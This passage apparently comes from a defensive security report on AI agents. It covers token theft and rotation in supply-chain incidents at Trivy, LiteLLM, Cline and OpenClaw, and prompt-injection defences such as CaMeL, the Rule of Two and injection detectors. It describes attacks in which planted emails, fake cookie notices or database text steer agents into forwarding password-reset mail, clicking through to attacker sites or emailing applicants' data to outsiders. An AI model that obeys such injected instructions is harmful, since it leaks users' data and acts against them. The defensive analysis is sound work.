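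Sources differ on how certain it is that the attack came through Trivy. Ishaan, a LiteLLM maintainer, wrote on the forum Hacker News that the team had "confirmed" it, and GitLab's *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026) also treats it as established. LiteLLM's own update is more cautious and says "we believe". Dholakia and Jaff call the route their "present understanding", with the security firm Mandiant still working to confirm the source.

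Outside evidence makes a link between the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks likely. BoostSecurity connects LiteLLM's build system to the Trivy attack and attributes both attacks to TeamPCP, whose name appears in the Trivy malware. A name in malware is easy to fake, as Aqua acknowledges, but the attacks also shared infrastructure. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* traces a domain to a third attack, on 23 March, against the code scanner KICS, and LiteLLM lists the same domain among the signs of infection. There is no record, however, of Trivy taking the publishing token from LiteLLM's build system.

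Snyk's account also conflicts with LiteLLM's on where the theft happened. Snyk places it on a GitHub Actions machine on 24 March, while Dholakia and Jaff name another build service, CircleCI. Snyk's date is doubtful too, because Aqua had removed all the malicious versions of Trivy by early on 23 March. According to Snyk, LiteLLM installed Trivy through apt, a Linux package manager. If so, LiteLLM probably received the malicious release during the three hours it was available on 19 March, unless a cache had kept a copy. The thief would then have held the publishing token for about four and a half days before using it.

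Aqua advised anyone who had run a malicious version to rotate every secret the build could reach. LiteLLM's publishing token was one of those secrets, but the team would have known to rotate it only if they had discovered before 24 March that their pipeline had run a malicious version.

### Open sessions end

A server can check a token once, when a connection opens, or check it again while the connection is in use. The difference matters for OpenClaw's gateway because it communicates with a user's devices over WebSockets, which can stay open for a long time.

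In CVE-2026-41356, when the owner rotated a device's token, the gateway stopped accepting the old token for new connections but left existing ones open. A thief who had connected before the rotation could therefore keep using the device's access until the connection closed. The rotation would have looked successful to the owner, even if they tested the old token, because the gateway would have rejected it on a new connection.

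To prevent this, the gateway has to record which token opened each connection and close those connections when the token changes. An owner whose version lacks this protection can disconnect everyone by restarting the gateway after changing the token.

Access tokens can cause a similar delay even without an open connection. Some authorization servers issue access tokens that contain their own expiry time and a signature. A mail server can check such a token quickly without contacting the authorization server, but this check does not show whether someone has revoked the token. In their 2013 standard for token revocation, Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu explain that stopping these tokens immediately requires additional communication between the two servers. Without it, a thief can keep using the token until it expires, perhaps for another hour after the user disconnects the agent.

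### The new token is no stronger than its requester's rights

To rotate (replace) a token, someone sends the server a request using a token, so an attacker with a stolen token may be able to send that request too. The server has to decide what the replacement token will be allowed to do.

OpenClaw's gateway let callers choose the scopes of a device's new token without checking them against the caller's own (CVE-2026-32922). A caller who had permission only to manage device pairing could request a replacement token with administrator scopes for a paired device, and the gateway would issue it. The attack through CVE-2026-25253 showed that someone with an administrator's token can turn off OpenClaw's safeguards and run commands on the computer.

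The fix was to require the new scopes to be a subset of the caller's:

S(new) ⊆ S(caller)

A caller with the scopes {pairing, read} can then request {read} or {pairing, read}, but not {pairing, admin}. Under this rule, a thief who rotates a stolen token gains no extra access.

However, the rule checks only the caller's scopes, and a device may have fewer rights than the person who manages it. Suppose an administrator has approved a phone only for reading. A request to give the phone administrator scopes would still pass, because the administrator has those scopes. In CVE-2026-42422, OpenClaw's rotation function could issue a token for a role that nobody had approved for the device, bypassing the approval normally required for a new role.

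A rotation function therefore needs both limits:

S(new) ⊆ S(caller) ∩ S(approved for the device)

The symbol ∩ means that a scope must be in both sets. In the example, the administrator can renew the phone's permission to read but needs the usual approval to add any other permission.

If an attacker has already used one of these flaws to obtain a stronger token, replacing the stolen token leaves the stronger one active. Investigators therefore have to review every token the gateway has issued since the theft, including those for devices that seem unrelated.

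### A short lifetime limits the damage

Limiting access tokens to an hour gives little protection if the thief also has the refresh token. The simplest design for an agent framework stores both in the same file or database record, and a thief who copies it has access for as long as the refresh token works. The Google Workspace skill that printed both tokens had the same problem.

OAuth requires a program that can keep a secret, such as one on a company's server, to prove its identity when it uses a refresh token, so a thief can't use the token alone. However, an agent framework often stores this secret on the same server as the token, so an intruder can copy both. Programs that run on users' own computers generally can't keep such a secret.

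A safer design gives the refresh token to a separate service, which supplies the agent with one access token at a time. An intruder who can read only the agent's memory then gets at most an hour of access. If the intruder can also send requests to the service, they may be able to get more tokens, so the service has to stop issuing them when the owner suspects a theft.

LiteLLM had a related problem when attackers got in again in October. After the March attack, the company had begun replacing its stored publishing passwords with short-lived credentials that registries issue to a particular build pipeline. This makes it much harder to steal a password and upload a package directly, as the attacker did in March. But LiteLLM said that on 21 October its pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

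The attackers targeted the credentials that controlled the pipeline. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that someone had committed to a public repository in May, which led to the theft of three GitHub tokens. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used these tokens to push the malicious change and to approve it. The GitHub tokens served the same purpose as a refresh token, because whoever held them could make the pipeline publish even if its own credentials expired quickly.

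Two days later, LiteLLM replaced the key that signed its Docker images. In November it switched to a signing method that stores no key, so there is none to steal or rotate. This method still would not protect a pipeline that accepts an attacker's changes.

### Reuse of an old refresh token reveals a thief

Refresh-token rotation can sometimes detect a theft as well as limit it. The method in the 2025 OAuth guidance by Lodderstedt and colleagues works like this:

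1. The program presents its current refresh token, R1.
2. The authorization server returns a new access token and a new refresh token, R2. It stops accepting R1 but remembers that R1 and R2 came from the same grant.
3. If anyone presents R1 again, the server concludes that two parties have had a copy.
4. The server can't tell which of them is the thief, so it revokes R2 as well. The user has to log in again.

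Lodderstedt and colleagues require programs that cannot keep a secret to use either this method or tokens bound to their holder. Whether the method works depends on what happens after a thief copies R1.

**The client refreshes first.** The agent exchanges R1 for R2 before the thief uses R1. If the thief then presents R1, the server refuses it and revokes R2. The thief gets no new access token, although any access token they copied along with R1 may work until it expires. The user has to reconnect the agent, which may alert them that something was wrong. If the thief never presents R1, the server can't detect the theft, but the stolen refresh token is useless.

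**The thief refreshes first.** The thief exchanges R1 for R2 and receives a working access token. The agent still has R1. When its own access token expires, it presents R1 and triggers the alarm, and the server revokes whatever refresh token the thief then holds. If access tokens last an hour and the agent refreshes as soon as each one expires, this happens within an hour of the thief's first refresh. But the thief may have obtained another access token just before the alarm. If the mail server cannot learn about revocation, the thief has at most about two hours in total:

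1 hour until the agent's next refresh + 1 hour left on the last access token = 2 hours

**The client stays idle.** The thief exchanges the stolen refresh token, R1, for R2, then R2 for R3, and so on. The agent is switched off, or its user has stopped using it, so nobody presents R1 again. The server receives what looks like an ordinary series of refreshes and raises no alarm, so the theft can continue for months.

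Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that refresh tokens expire after a period without use. That helps if a thief finds a token from an agent that has been idle for a while. Idle agents are common because people try many products and rarely disconnect the ones they abandon. But once the thief has started refreshing, their own requests count as use and keep the grant alive. Only a fixed end date, or an event such as the user withdrawing consent, will then stop them.

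The method also fails against an intruder who can read every new token. Suppose an intruder with access to the agent's server checks the credential file every hour and copies each new access token. The agent does all the refreshing, so the intruder never needs to use a refresh token. Nobody reuses an old refresh token, so nothing triggers an alarm. The intruder on the Langflow decoy, who had installed an hourly scheduled task, could have collected tokens this way. Replacing the refresh token by hand would not have helped either, because the replacement would have gone into the same file.

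### False alarms from parallel agents

Reuse detection assumes that one program holds each refresh token. Agents often break this assumption because users run several copies at once, and all of them may read the same credential file.

Suppose two agents share R1 and an access token that is about to expire. Both notice at the same moment and send R1 to the server. The server gives R2 to the agent whose request arrives first. It then receives R1 from the other agent, treats this as a theft and revokes R2. Both agents lose access in the middle of their tasks, although nobody has stolen anything. A single agent can also cause the server to revoke R2 if its connection fails before R2 arrives and it sends R1 again.

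Some authorization servers accept the old token for a short grace period after issuing a new one. This prevents most of these collisions, but a thief who presents the old token during that period will not trigger an alarm. A few seconds is usually enough for two agents on the same computer and gives a thief little time, while several minutes would weaken the protection much more.

It is better to stop the agents from competing. One process can do all the refreshing and give the others only access tokens, or each agent can have its own grant. Separate grants also let the user revoke one agent's access without interrupting the rest. They make alarms more informative too, because users who have to log in again every few days after their agents collide are unlikely to suspect a thief the next time the server asks.

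### How long the thief keeps access

The useful measure of a response is the exposure:

exposure = time of effective revocation − time of theft

Revocation shuts an attacker out only once every credential they hold has stopped working and every session they opened has ended. A company may announce that it has rotated its credentials long before then. For Cline and Trivy, the delay was at least as long as the time between the announcement and the next known misuse.

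| Case | Supposed rotation or containment | Next misuse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 9 February 2026 | 17 February | 8 days |
| Trivy, after the February theft | 1 March | 19 March | 18 days |
| Trivy, after the hijacked tags | 19 March | 22 March | 3 days |

At Trivy, 20 days passed between the theft on 27 February and the hijacking of the tags, and 18 of them came after the supposed rotation on 1 March. Faster detection in February could have shortened the exposure by only about two days, while a complete rotation could have prevented the remaining 18 days of exposure and the thefts from other projects' build systems.

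The length of Cline's exposure is less certain because nobody has proved when the thief took the npm token. If the thief used the nightly jobs, the theft happened between 31 January, when those jobs began to fail strangely, and 9 February. In that case, the exposure lasted 8 to 17 days before the unauthorised release.

The master key in LiteLLM's October incident became public in May, between 143 and 173 days before the malicious release. It is unclear when in that period the thief found the key.

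All these gaps depend partly on when the attacker chose to act. An attacker who still had access to Trivy on 2 March could have moved the tags that day. The gap would then have been much shorter, even though the rotation was just as incomplete. A week with no sign of the attacker is therefore weak evidence that the rotation worked.

### An order of steps that works

The safe response to a stolen token is to revoke it before issuing a replacement, which means that some services will stop. Aqua's scheduled jobs failed for a day and a half while it replaced one token. Companies therefore prefer to issue the new token before revoking the old one. That is sensible in a routine rotation, but after a theft the overlap gives the thief time to copy the replacement.

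1. **Stop the intruder's code.** Disconnect the affected server, remove the malicious extension or suspend the build jobs. Otherwise the intruder can read each new token as it arrives.
2. **List everything the intruder could have read.** Include refresh tokens, signing keys and tokens that belong to individual accounts, which an organisation's management page may not show. Add any tokens issued since the theft, because the intruder may have created some of them.
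3. **Revoke all of these before storing any replacement.** If that is impossible, start with the credentials that can read or create others.
4. **End open sessions.** Restart servers that keep connections open, and assume that the thief can use an access token until it expires if the service cannot cancel it sooner.
5. **Try every old credential.** Each one should fail at the service that used to accept it, including when someone uses it to request a new token.
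6. **Issue the replacements from a clean machine.** Limit each one to the rights that its owner has approved, keep refresh tokens away from the agent, and give every agent its own grant.
7. **Investigate any later use of an old token.** It may be a forgotten program or two agents colliding, but until someone has identified the sender, treat it as the thief and check the list from step 2 again.

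## Designs that limit what an injected agent can do

Replacing stolen tokens limits the damage after an attack has succeeded. Developers can also limit the damage in advance by assuming that the model will sometimes follow injected instructions and restricting what the agent can then do.

Suppose the agent from the inbox example is summarising the morning's Gmail. One email contains instructions to find the user's password-reset messages, forward them to an outside address and delete the originals. In the simplest agent, a single model reads all the mail and can use a token that permits reading, sending and deleting. If the model follows the instructions, nothing else prevents the theft.

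### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against giving one agent all three parts of what he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The inbox agent has all three, and removing any one of them prevents the theft.

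Sending is the easiest capability to remove. An agent that summarizes email needs only Gmail's read-only scope, and a token limited to that scope can't be used to forward or delete messages. But the agent may have other ways to send data out. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, load an image or show the user a link, because the URL can contain stolen text. If the summary displays an image from the attacker's server, the image's URL could leak a reset code.

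A company can close such routes in its own product, but not in an agent that a user has assembled from different suppliers' MCP servers. Servers that are safe alone may be dangerous in combination. Willison also describes a single MCP server, for GitHub, that had the whole trifecta. It could read public issues and private repositories, and create pull requests that anyone could see.

The trifecta is about data theft, so it does not cover an agent that cannot send data but can delete the user's mail. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to any action that changes something. It allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session, which is a run that starts with an empty context. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent. Meta applies the rule to an email assistant similar to the one in the inbox example.

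| Property the agent lacks | How the inbox agent would work | What the planted email could do |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads only mail from trusted senders. | Nothing, because the model never sees it |
| Sensitive data or systems | It runs in a test mailbox. | Trigger actions that do no real harm |
| Changing things or communicating | It reads everything but sends only to trusted recipients, or after the user approves the draft. | Distort the summary |

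An agent may also switch capabilities during a session. For example, it can browse the web without access to private data, then permanently turn off outside communication before opening internal files.

The rule depends on the developer classifying each property correctly, and mistakes are easy to make. An email from a trusted sender may contain an attacker's text that the sender's assistant forwarded, as in the email worm that Greshake and colleagues predicted. A developer might also have classified Cline's issue-sorting job as having no sensitive access, although an attacker could use it to reach the publishing tokens.

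Meta acknowledges that users may approve a request without reading it, and that requiring approval works poorly for background tasks. The rule also doesn't cover lesser harms, such as false information in the agent's answer.

### Six patterns for restricting an agent

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current language models, so each pattern makes the agent less flexible.

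With a **fixed action list**, the model chooses from prewritten commands and never sees their results. It could respond to "tidy up my newsletters" by choosing a command that archives them, without reading an email that contains injected instructions. But it could not summarise the emails, because it never reads them. The nine fixed tasks in Claude for Chrome are similar, except that Claude reads text written by strangers during some of them.

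**Planning before reading.** The agent commits to a list of tool calls before it opens any mail. If the user asks for a summary of today's mail, the list would be to fetch today's messages and show a summary. A malicious email cannot add a forwarding step, because the framework runs only the calls on the list. It can still influence the content of those calls, such as the text of a summary the user asked the agent to send to a colleague. The design is also weak when the listed tools are powerful. For example, if the plan is to search for files and move them, an injection can change which files are moved and where. The agent also cannot do tasks in which the next step depends on what it has just read.

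**Processing each item separately** prevents an injected instruction in one email from affecting how the agent treats other messages. A separate model call reads each email and may return only a narrow answer, such as a category or whether the message is urgent. Ordinary code or another model then combines the answers. The injected instruction can still cause its own email to be marked as urgent. The user gets a sorted list instead of a written summary, because free text could carry the instruction to the model that combines the results.

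In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models with different privileges. The privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model processes that text but has no tools. If the user asks for a summary of an email, for example, the quarantined model's summary is stored in a named variable, and the privileged model can instruct the software to display that variable without receiving its contents. A malicious email therefore reaches only a model that cannot forward or delete anything. The email can still make the summary false. If the task is to draft a reply, it can also make the quarantined model hide private data in the draft, using characters that are invisible on screen.

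**Generated code.** The privileged model writes a short program instead of a list of calls. The program can include loops and conditions, so it can handle a request such as "notify everyone I met last week". As with a fixed plan, an injection cannot add actions but can influence the contents of the planned ones. The program has to cover every case, and the model must write it before reading any of the mail.

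**Dropping untrusted text from the context.** This pattern protects against an injection in the user's own prompt, such as in text copied from a hostile website. The software turns the prompt into a mailbox search, then removes the prompt before the model writes up the results. The copied text can influence the search but not the answer. The pattern doesn't protect against the planted email, which arrives with the search results. It also removes any instructions the user gave about how to write the answer.

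Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant could plan its actions in advance, or use two models, with little loss of usefulness, because strangers' text should rarely decide which actions it takes. This is true of the morning summary but less true of another of their examples, replying to an email with the information its sender wants. In that case the email legitimately decides what the agent looks up, so a hostile sender could ask for something private.

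### How CaMeL tracks where data came from

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, introduces CaMeL, which combines the two-model pattern with generated code and a record of where every value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the paper found a flaw in his own two-model design. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to get the address from the notes. If an attacker has planted text there, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the agent would then follow its plan and send the document to the wrong person.

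CaMeL handles a request as follows:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the quarantined model extracts it in a set format, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their labels, so an address taken from the notes is as untrusted as the notes.
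4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy for that tool. The policy for sending mail might require a trusted recipient. If the check fails, the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user.

For the morning summary, the program would fetch the messages, have the quarantined model summarise them and display the result. The first two steps are enough to stop the forwarding and deletion. The labels matter if the user also wants the summary sent to a colleague whose address is in the mailbox. A stranger's email could supply a false address, but the label would show that the address came from an email, and the interpreter would require the user's approval before sending the message.

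### How many tasks CaMeL completes

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel software. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a completion rate of 67%. Later tests by other teams found lower rates. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks (30%) and stopped all 629 attacks. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 open models, most of them small. On average, the models completed 59.4% of tasks without a defence and 24.9% with CaMeL.

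CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it in systems where one agent delegates work to others, using a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Small models often cannot write a working program, and one failed to do so in 68% of runs in tests by Xu and colleagues. Stronger models mostly fail because they have to plan before seeing the tools' results. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that a tool's result often revealed the need for an extra step when the program could no longer change. The researchers also had to add a description of each tool's output format, because the privileged model writes code to handle output it has never seen.

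*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its completion rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies, so their 13.4-point drop reflects only the effect of planning ahead. A company that also wanted protection against a false recipient address would probably see a larger drop.

CaMeL is slow as well. In Xu and colleagues' tests, it processed more than three times as much text per task as the undefended agent, partly because it repeatedly tried to repair broken programs. *ToolFence* (2026) also found it much slower than defences that filter text or adjust the prompt. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that such delays limit the use of these designs in agents that must respond quickly.

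### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add an action to the plan. The planted email can still corrupt the summary, for example by adding a fake warning from the user's bank with a phone number to call. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL does not inspect what it shows the user, who may act on it. CaMeL also treats everything in the user's request as trusted, including any text the user pasted from elsewhere.

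An attacker can also influence which part of the plan runs. If the plan contains the step "if any message is urgent, notify my manager", a stranger can trigger the notification by making an email look urgent. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering. They demonstrated it on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The plans included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the researchers put a fake notice in an advertisement, and the agent clicked through to a website of their choice. Neither of the two additional checks they tried stopped such attacks reliably.

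CaMeL's labels also miss some leaks. CaMeL labels a variable as secret if the program changes it after examining a secret, but leaving a variable unchanged can reveal a secret too. In a simplified version of an example from Garby and colleagues, a variable starts as "yes", and the program changes it to "no" only if a bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable stays "yes" and gets no label, so a later step may send it to anyone. The planted email cannot write such a program, so this gap matters mainly when the user's request happens to produce one.

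The guarantee can also fail when agents give each other instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The coordinating agent treated the database text as untrusted but included it in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treats requests as trusted, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

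Finally, somebody has to write and maintain the policies. Tallam and Miller expect this to become unmanageable in companies with hundreds of tools, where different teams write overlapping rules. Strict policies also produce more approval requests, and users who see too many start approving them without reading them. Approval gives even less protection if an attacker's code can press the approval button, as in the Dispatch attack.

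### Successors to CaMeL in 2026

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem between agents with a design called multi-CaMeL. An agent must send its instructions and any data from tools separately, and the interpreter refuses to run a request that mixes them. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL completed only slightly fewer tasks than ordinary CaMeL.

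Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that use a screen. Their privileged model writes a long plan with a branch for each situation it predicts, such as a login page or a cookie notice. They report that the agent keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance when it gets five plans per task and a task counts as completed if any of them works. With one plan per task, the figure is 28%.

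Other successors to CaMeL change how the rules work. Garby and colleagues built an interpreter and used the proof checker Lean to prove that it tracks labels correctly. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL does with its policy checks turned off, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the model that reads untrusted text call some tools if the labels permit each call. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds checks on the plan before it runs, whereas CaMeL applies its policies only when the program reaches a tool call.

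CapLite, by Xu and colleagues, removes the security rules from the model entirely. The model still plans every action that changes something before it reads any untrusted text, but ordinary code allows an action only if the user's request includes the recipient, amount or other target. A request for a summary includes no recipient, so the inbox agent could not forward anything. If the user asked it to reply to whoever sent the latest invoice, it would have to ask for confirmation, because the address appears only in the mail. CapLite does not protect the text of a message or the final answer.

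Xu and colleagues compared CapLite with CaMeL and three other defences, Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT. The agent's own model writes a list of permitted actions in Progent, a map of planned tool calls in IPIGuard, and a planned sequence of tool calls with limits on each in DRIFT.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Text fragments processed per task |
|---|---|---|---|
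| None | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

Except for CapLite, each defence that stopped more attacks also completed fewer tasks. If a model writes a poor list of permitted actions, attacks can get through, whereas a poor CaMeL program usually fails to run. CapLite avoids both problems but still completes fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. This is partly due to the use of small models, whose plans left out a necessary action in 43% of CapLite's failures on ordinary tasks.

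These results all come from benchmarks, so they do not show how the designs would perform in daily use, where a user might rephrase a failed request or give up on the agent.

### Trained resistance and injection detectors

Developers can also make injections less likely to succeed without restricting the agent. In trained resistance, the model learns from examples to ignore instructions in emails and web pages. A detector is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that looks for injections in text entering or leaving the main model. With these defenses, the inbox agent would keep all its tools and could still change its plan as it reads. The planted email would fail if the model ignored it or the detector caught it. Otherwise, the attacker could do anything the agent's token permits.

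Both methods often look excellent in tests that use a fixed set of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences, including trained models and detectors, against attackers who adapted to each one. Earlier reports had found that almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences, but the adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The result shows that the defences can be broken, but it doesn't measure how often they fail in use, because these attackers had far more time and computing power than an ordinary criminal would spend on one mailbox. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

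Text filters on shell commands have also proved unreliable. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that researchers bypassed them in 10 of 11 open-source agents.

Newer results are mixed. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, on tasks that require more replanning than AgentDojo's. Attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time, up from 1.9% on AgentDojo, even though they did not adapt to the defence. The model completed 53.4% of tasks, down from about 80%.

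The latest commercial models resist known attacks much better. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 without CaMeL, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none of 949 against GPT-5.5. Better training against injections is a more likely explanation than greater ability alone, because Xu and colleagues found that larger open models followed injections more often than smaller ones.

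Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's result as immunity, because the test used a fixed set of attacks and a large public competition had found successful attacks on every leading model it tested. Even with no successes in 949 attempts, the true success rate for these attacks could be as high as 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have about a 33% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.996^100).

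### Guarantees against usefulness

Supporters of strict separation argue that a defense has to hold against an attacker who is searching for gaps in it. Willison calls a product that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security, because attackers keep trying until they find one that gets through. The results of Nasr and colleagues support this view. CaMeL limits the agent's actions however the attacker words the email, so the defense doesn't depend on predicting the wording.

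The argument against these limits is that people will not use an agent that fails at much of its work. Some tasks also require an agent to follow a stranger's instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that may need to follow outside documentation to install a program. The same paper describes "label explosion", in which so many sources influence each value that everything ends up with every label and policies can no longer distinguish safe data from unsafe. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that the two-model pattern reduces this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the planning model. Even with this pattern, a summary of 50 emails carries the labels of all 50.

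Better models weaken both arguments. They lose fewer tasks under CaMeL, but they also resist most known attacks without it. The remaining disagreement is largely about attacks that nobody has tried yet. Separation is worth the lost tasks if a single successful attack would be very damaging, because test results are weak evidence of how a model will handle new attacks. If the worst outcome is a misleading summary, separation adds little, since CaMeL does not prevent that.

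That favours choosing a defence for each action rather than one for the whole agent. Tallam and Miller propose three levels of checking for CaMeL. Reading needs only a basic check, and changes within the user's own account need a quick confirmation if untrusted data is involved. Anything irreversible or visible to outsiders needs the full policy check and strong approval. They have not tested this on CaMeL, so its effect on completion rates is unknown. In the inbox example, the summary would run without interruption, while forwarding the password-reset messages would require the user's approval. A detector would still help, because removing planted emails would reduce the number of requests that a tired user might approve by mistake.

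## Securing the servers, extensions and tokens around the agent

CaMeL and similar designs restrict which actions a model can trigger. They don't help when an attacker takes over an open server, uses a stolen token from another computer, or uses a script to click "Allow". The protections against those attacks are ordinary software, and they work the same way whether or not someone has fooled the model.

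Few of these weaknesses are new. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that companies deploying agents are repeating old mistakes, such as giving an agent a person's own login or leaving long-lived keys in configuration files. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains widely used login standards, had already told NIST that current AI practice often violates basic security principles.

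### Credentials issued for one job

Build systems that publish software have usually kept a registry token in storage for months or years. OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth for proving identity, lets them do without one. npm and PyPI both support this kind of publishing:

1. The owner of a package tells the registry which repository and which build job may publish it.
2. When that job runs, the build service gives it a signed statement that names the repository and the job.
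3. The job sends the statement to the registry, which checks the signature and compares the details with the owner's settings.
4. If they match, the registry issues a token that can publish the package for a short time.

Cline already used this method for its normal releases. If it had also disabled publishing with tokens, the stolen token would have been useless on 17 February.

The method gives less protection against an attacker whose code runs inside the publishing job, because that code can request a token itself. To prevent the March breach, LiteLLM would have needed to delete the stored token and run its scanner in a separate job that could not request a publishing token.

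OpenID Connect publishing would not have stopped the October attack on LiteLLM, because the registry can check where a package came from but not whether its owner wanted to release it.

### Tokens tied to a key

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), a 2023 extension of OAuth with the standard number RFC 9449, makes a stolen token useless without a matching private key:

1. The program creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and gives the authorization server the public one.
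2. The authorization server issues an access token tied to a fingerprint of the public key.
3. For every request, the program signs a short proof with its private key. The proof includes the address of the request, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The receiving server checks the signature and rejects any proof that is too old, already used, or made for a different address.

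The address matters in cases like CVE-2026-25253, where OpenClaw's control page sent its gateway token to an attacker's server. If the gateway had required a proof of this kind, the attacker would have received the token and a proof that worked only for the attacker's address, and the real gateway would have rejected both.

A similar check would have stopped CVE-2025-34291, in which a hostile website made the victim's browser request new Langflow tokens. Browsers keep each site's stored keys separate, so the attacker's page could not have signed the request. The check would have worked only if Langflow required a proof for refreshing tokens as well as for using them.

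How much protection a private key gives depends on where it is stored. The malware that copied a victim's OpenClaw folder took the device's private key along with the gateway token. A key inside a security chip cannot be copied, but an intruder who controls the computer can still use the chip to sign. In AgentCorruption, tying the credentials to the agent's virtual machine would have stopped Zenity's researchers from using them on their own computers, but they could still have had the agent make the same requests for them.

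NIST recommends DPoP against many kinds of token theft but gives no figures on how many services accept it. Both the program and the server have to support DPoP, so a company cannot turn it on by itself for an agent that uses other companies' services.

Browsers have a related protection for login cookies. In a device-bound session, the browser creates a private key when the user logs in, ideally in the computer's security chip. The website then issues cookies that last only minutes and replaces them only if the browser proves it still has the key. A cookie that malware copies to another computer therefore soon stops working. Google developed a version for Chrome called Device Bound Session Credentials.

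Device-bound sessions would not have stopped any of the extension attacks, because those ran in the victim's own browser, which had the key. They would not have stopped CVE-2025-34291 either, because the browser attached the cookie to the forged request. They also do not protect a site whose signing key has leaked, as in Attias's attack on n8n, because the attacker can make new cookies.

### The Model Context Protocol's rules for tokens

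MCP's authorization rules, which its maintainers revised on 28 July 2026, limit each token to one MCP server, called its "audience". According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a program must name the server it plans to use when it requests a token. Every MCP server must check that a token was meant for it and reject any other.

Suppose a user connects an agent to a calendar server and a mail server, and the calendar server's operator is dishonest. The operator can misuse the calendar token, but the mail server will refuse it.

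An MCP server must not pass its caller's token to another service. If it needs data from Gmail, for example, it has to get a separate token from Google, as Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) explains. Some of the servers Kraishan studied appear to break this rule.

Under MCP's rules, the program on the user's side may send a server only tokens issued by that server's own authorization server. OpenClaw's control page made a similar mistake when it sent gateway tokens to servers they were not meant for, though MCP's rules do not govern that connection. The rules also ban access tokens from a web address's query string, where browser histories and server logs would record them.

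*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) counts six refinements in the July revision and notes that the core of the scheme predates it. One refinement guards against an attacker who runs one of several authorization servers that a program uses and tries to collect a login code issued by an honest one. The program must now record which server it expects a reply from, and if the reply names a different one, it must stop before sending the code anywhere. But servers do not yet have to name themselves, and a program may accept a reply without a name if the server has not advertised that it supplies one.

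The rules leave larger gaps:

- Authorization is optional for MCP as a whole. A server that runs on the user's own computer and communicates through standard input and output should instead take its credentials from the environment. Keys in environment variables, like those that leaked from Langflow servers and coding agents, are therefore within the rules.
- The audience restriction works only if the authorization server supports it.
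- Programs send ordinary tokens that are not tied to a key, so a thief can still use a stolen one at the right server.

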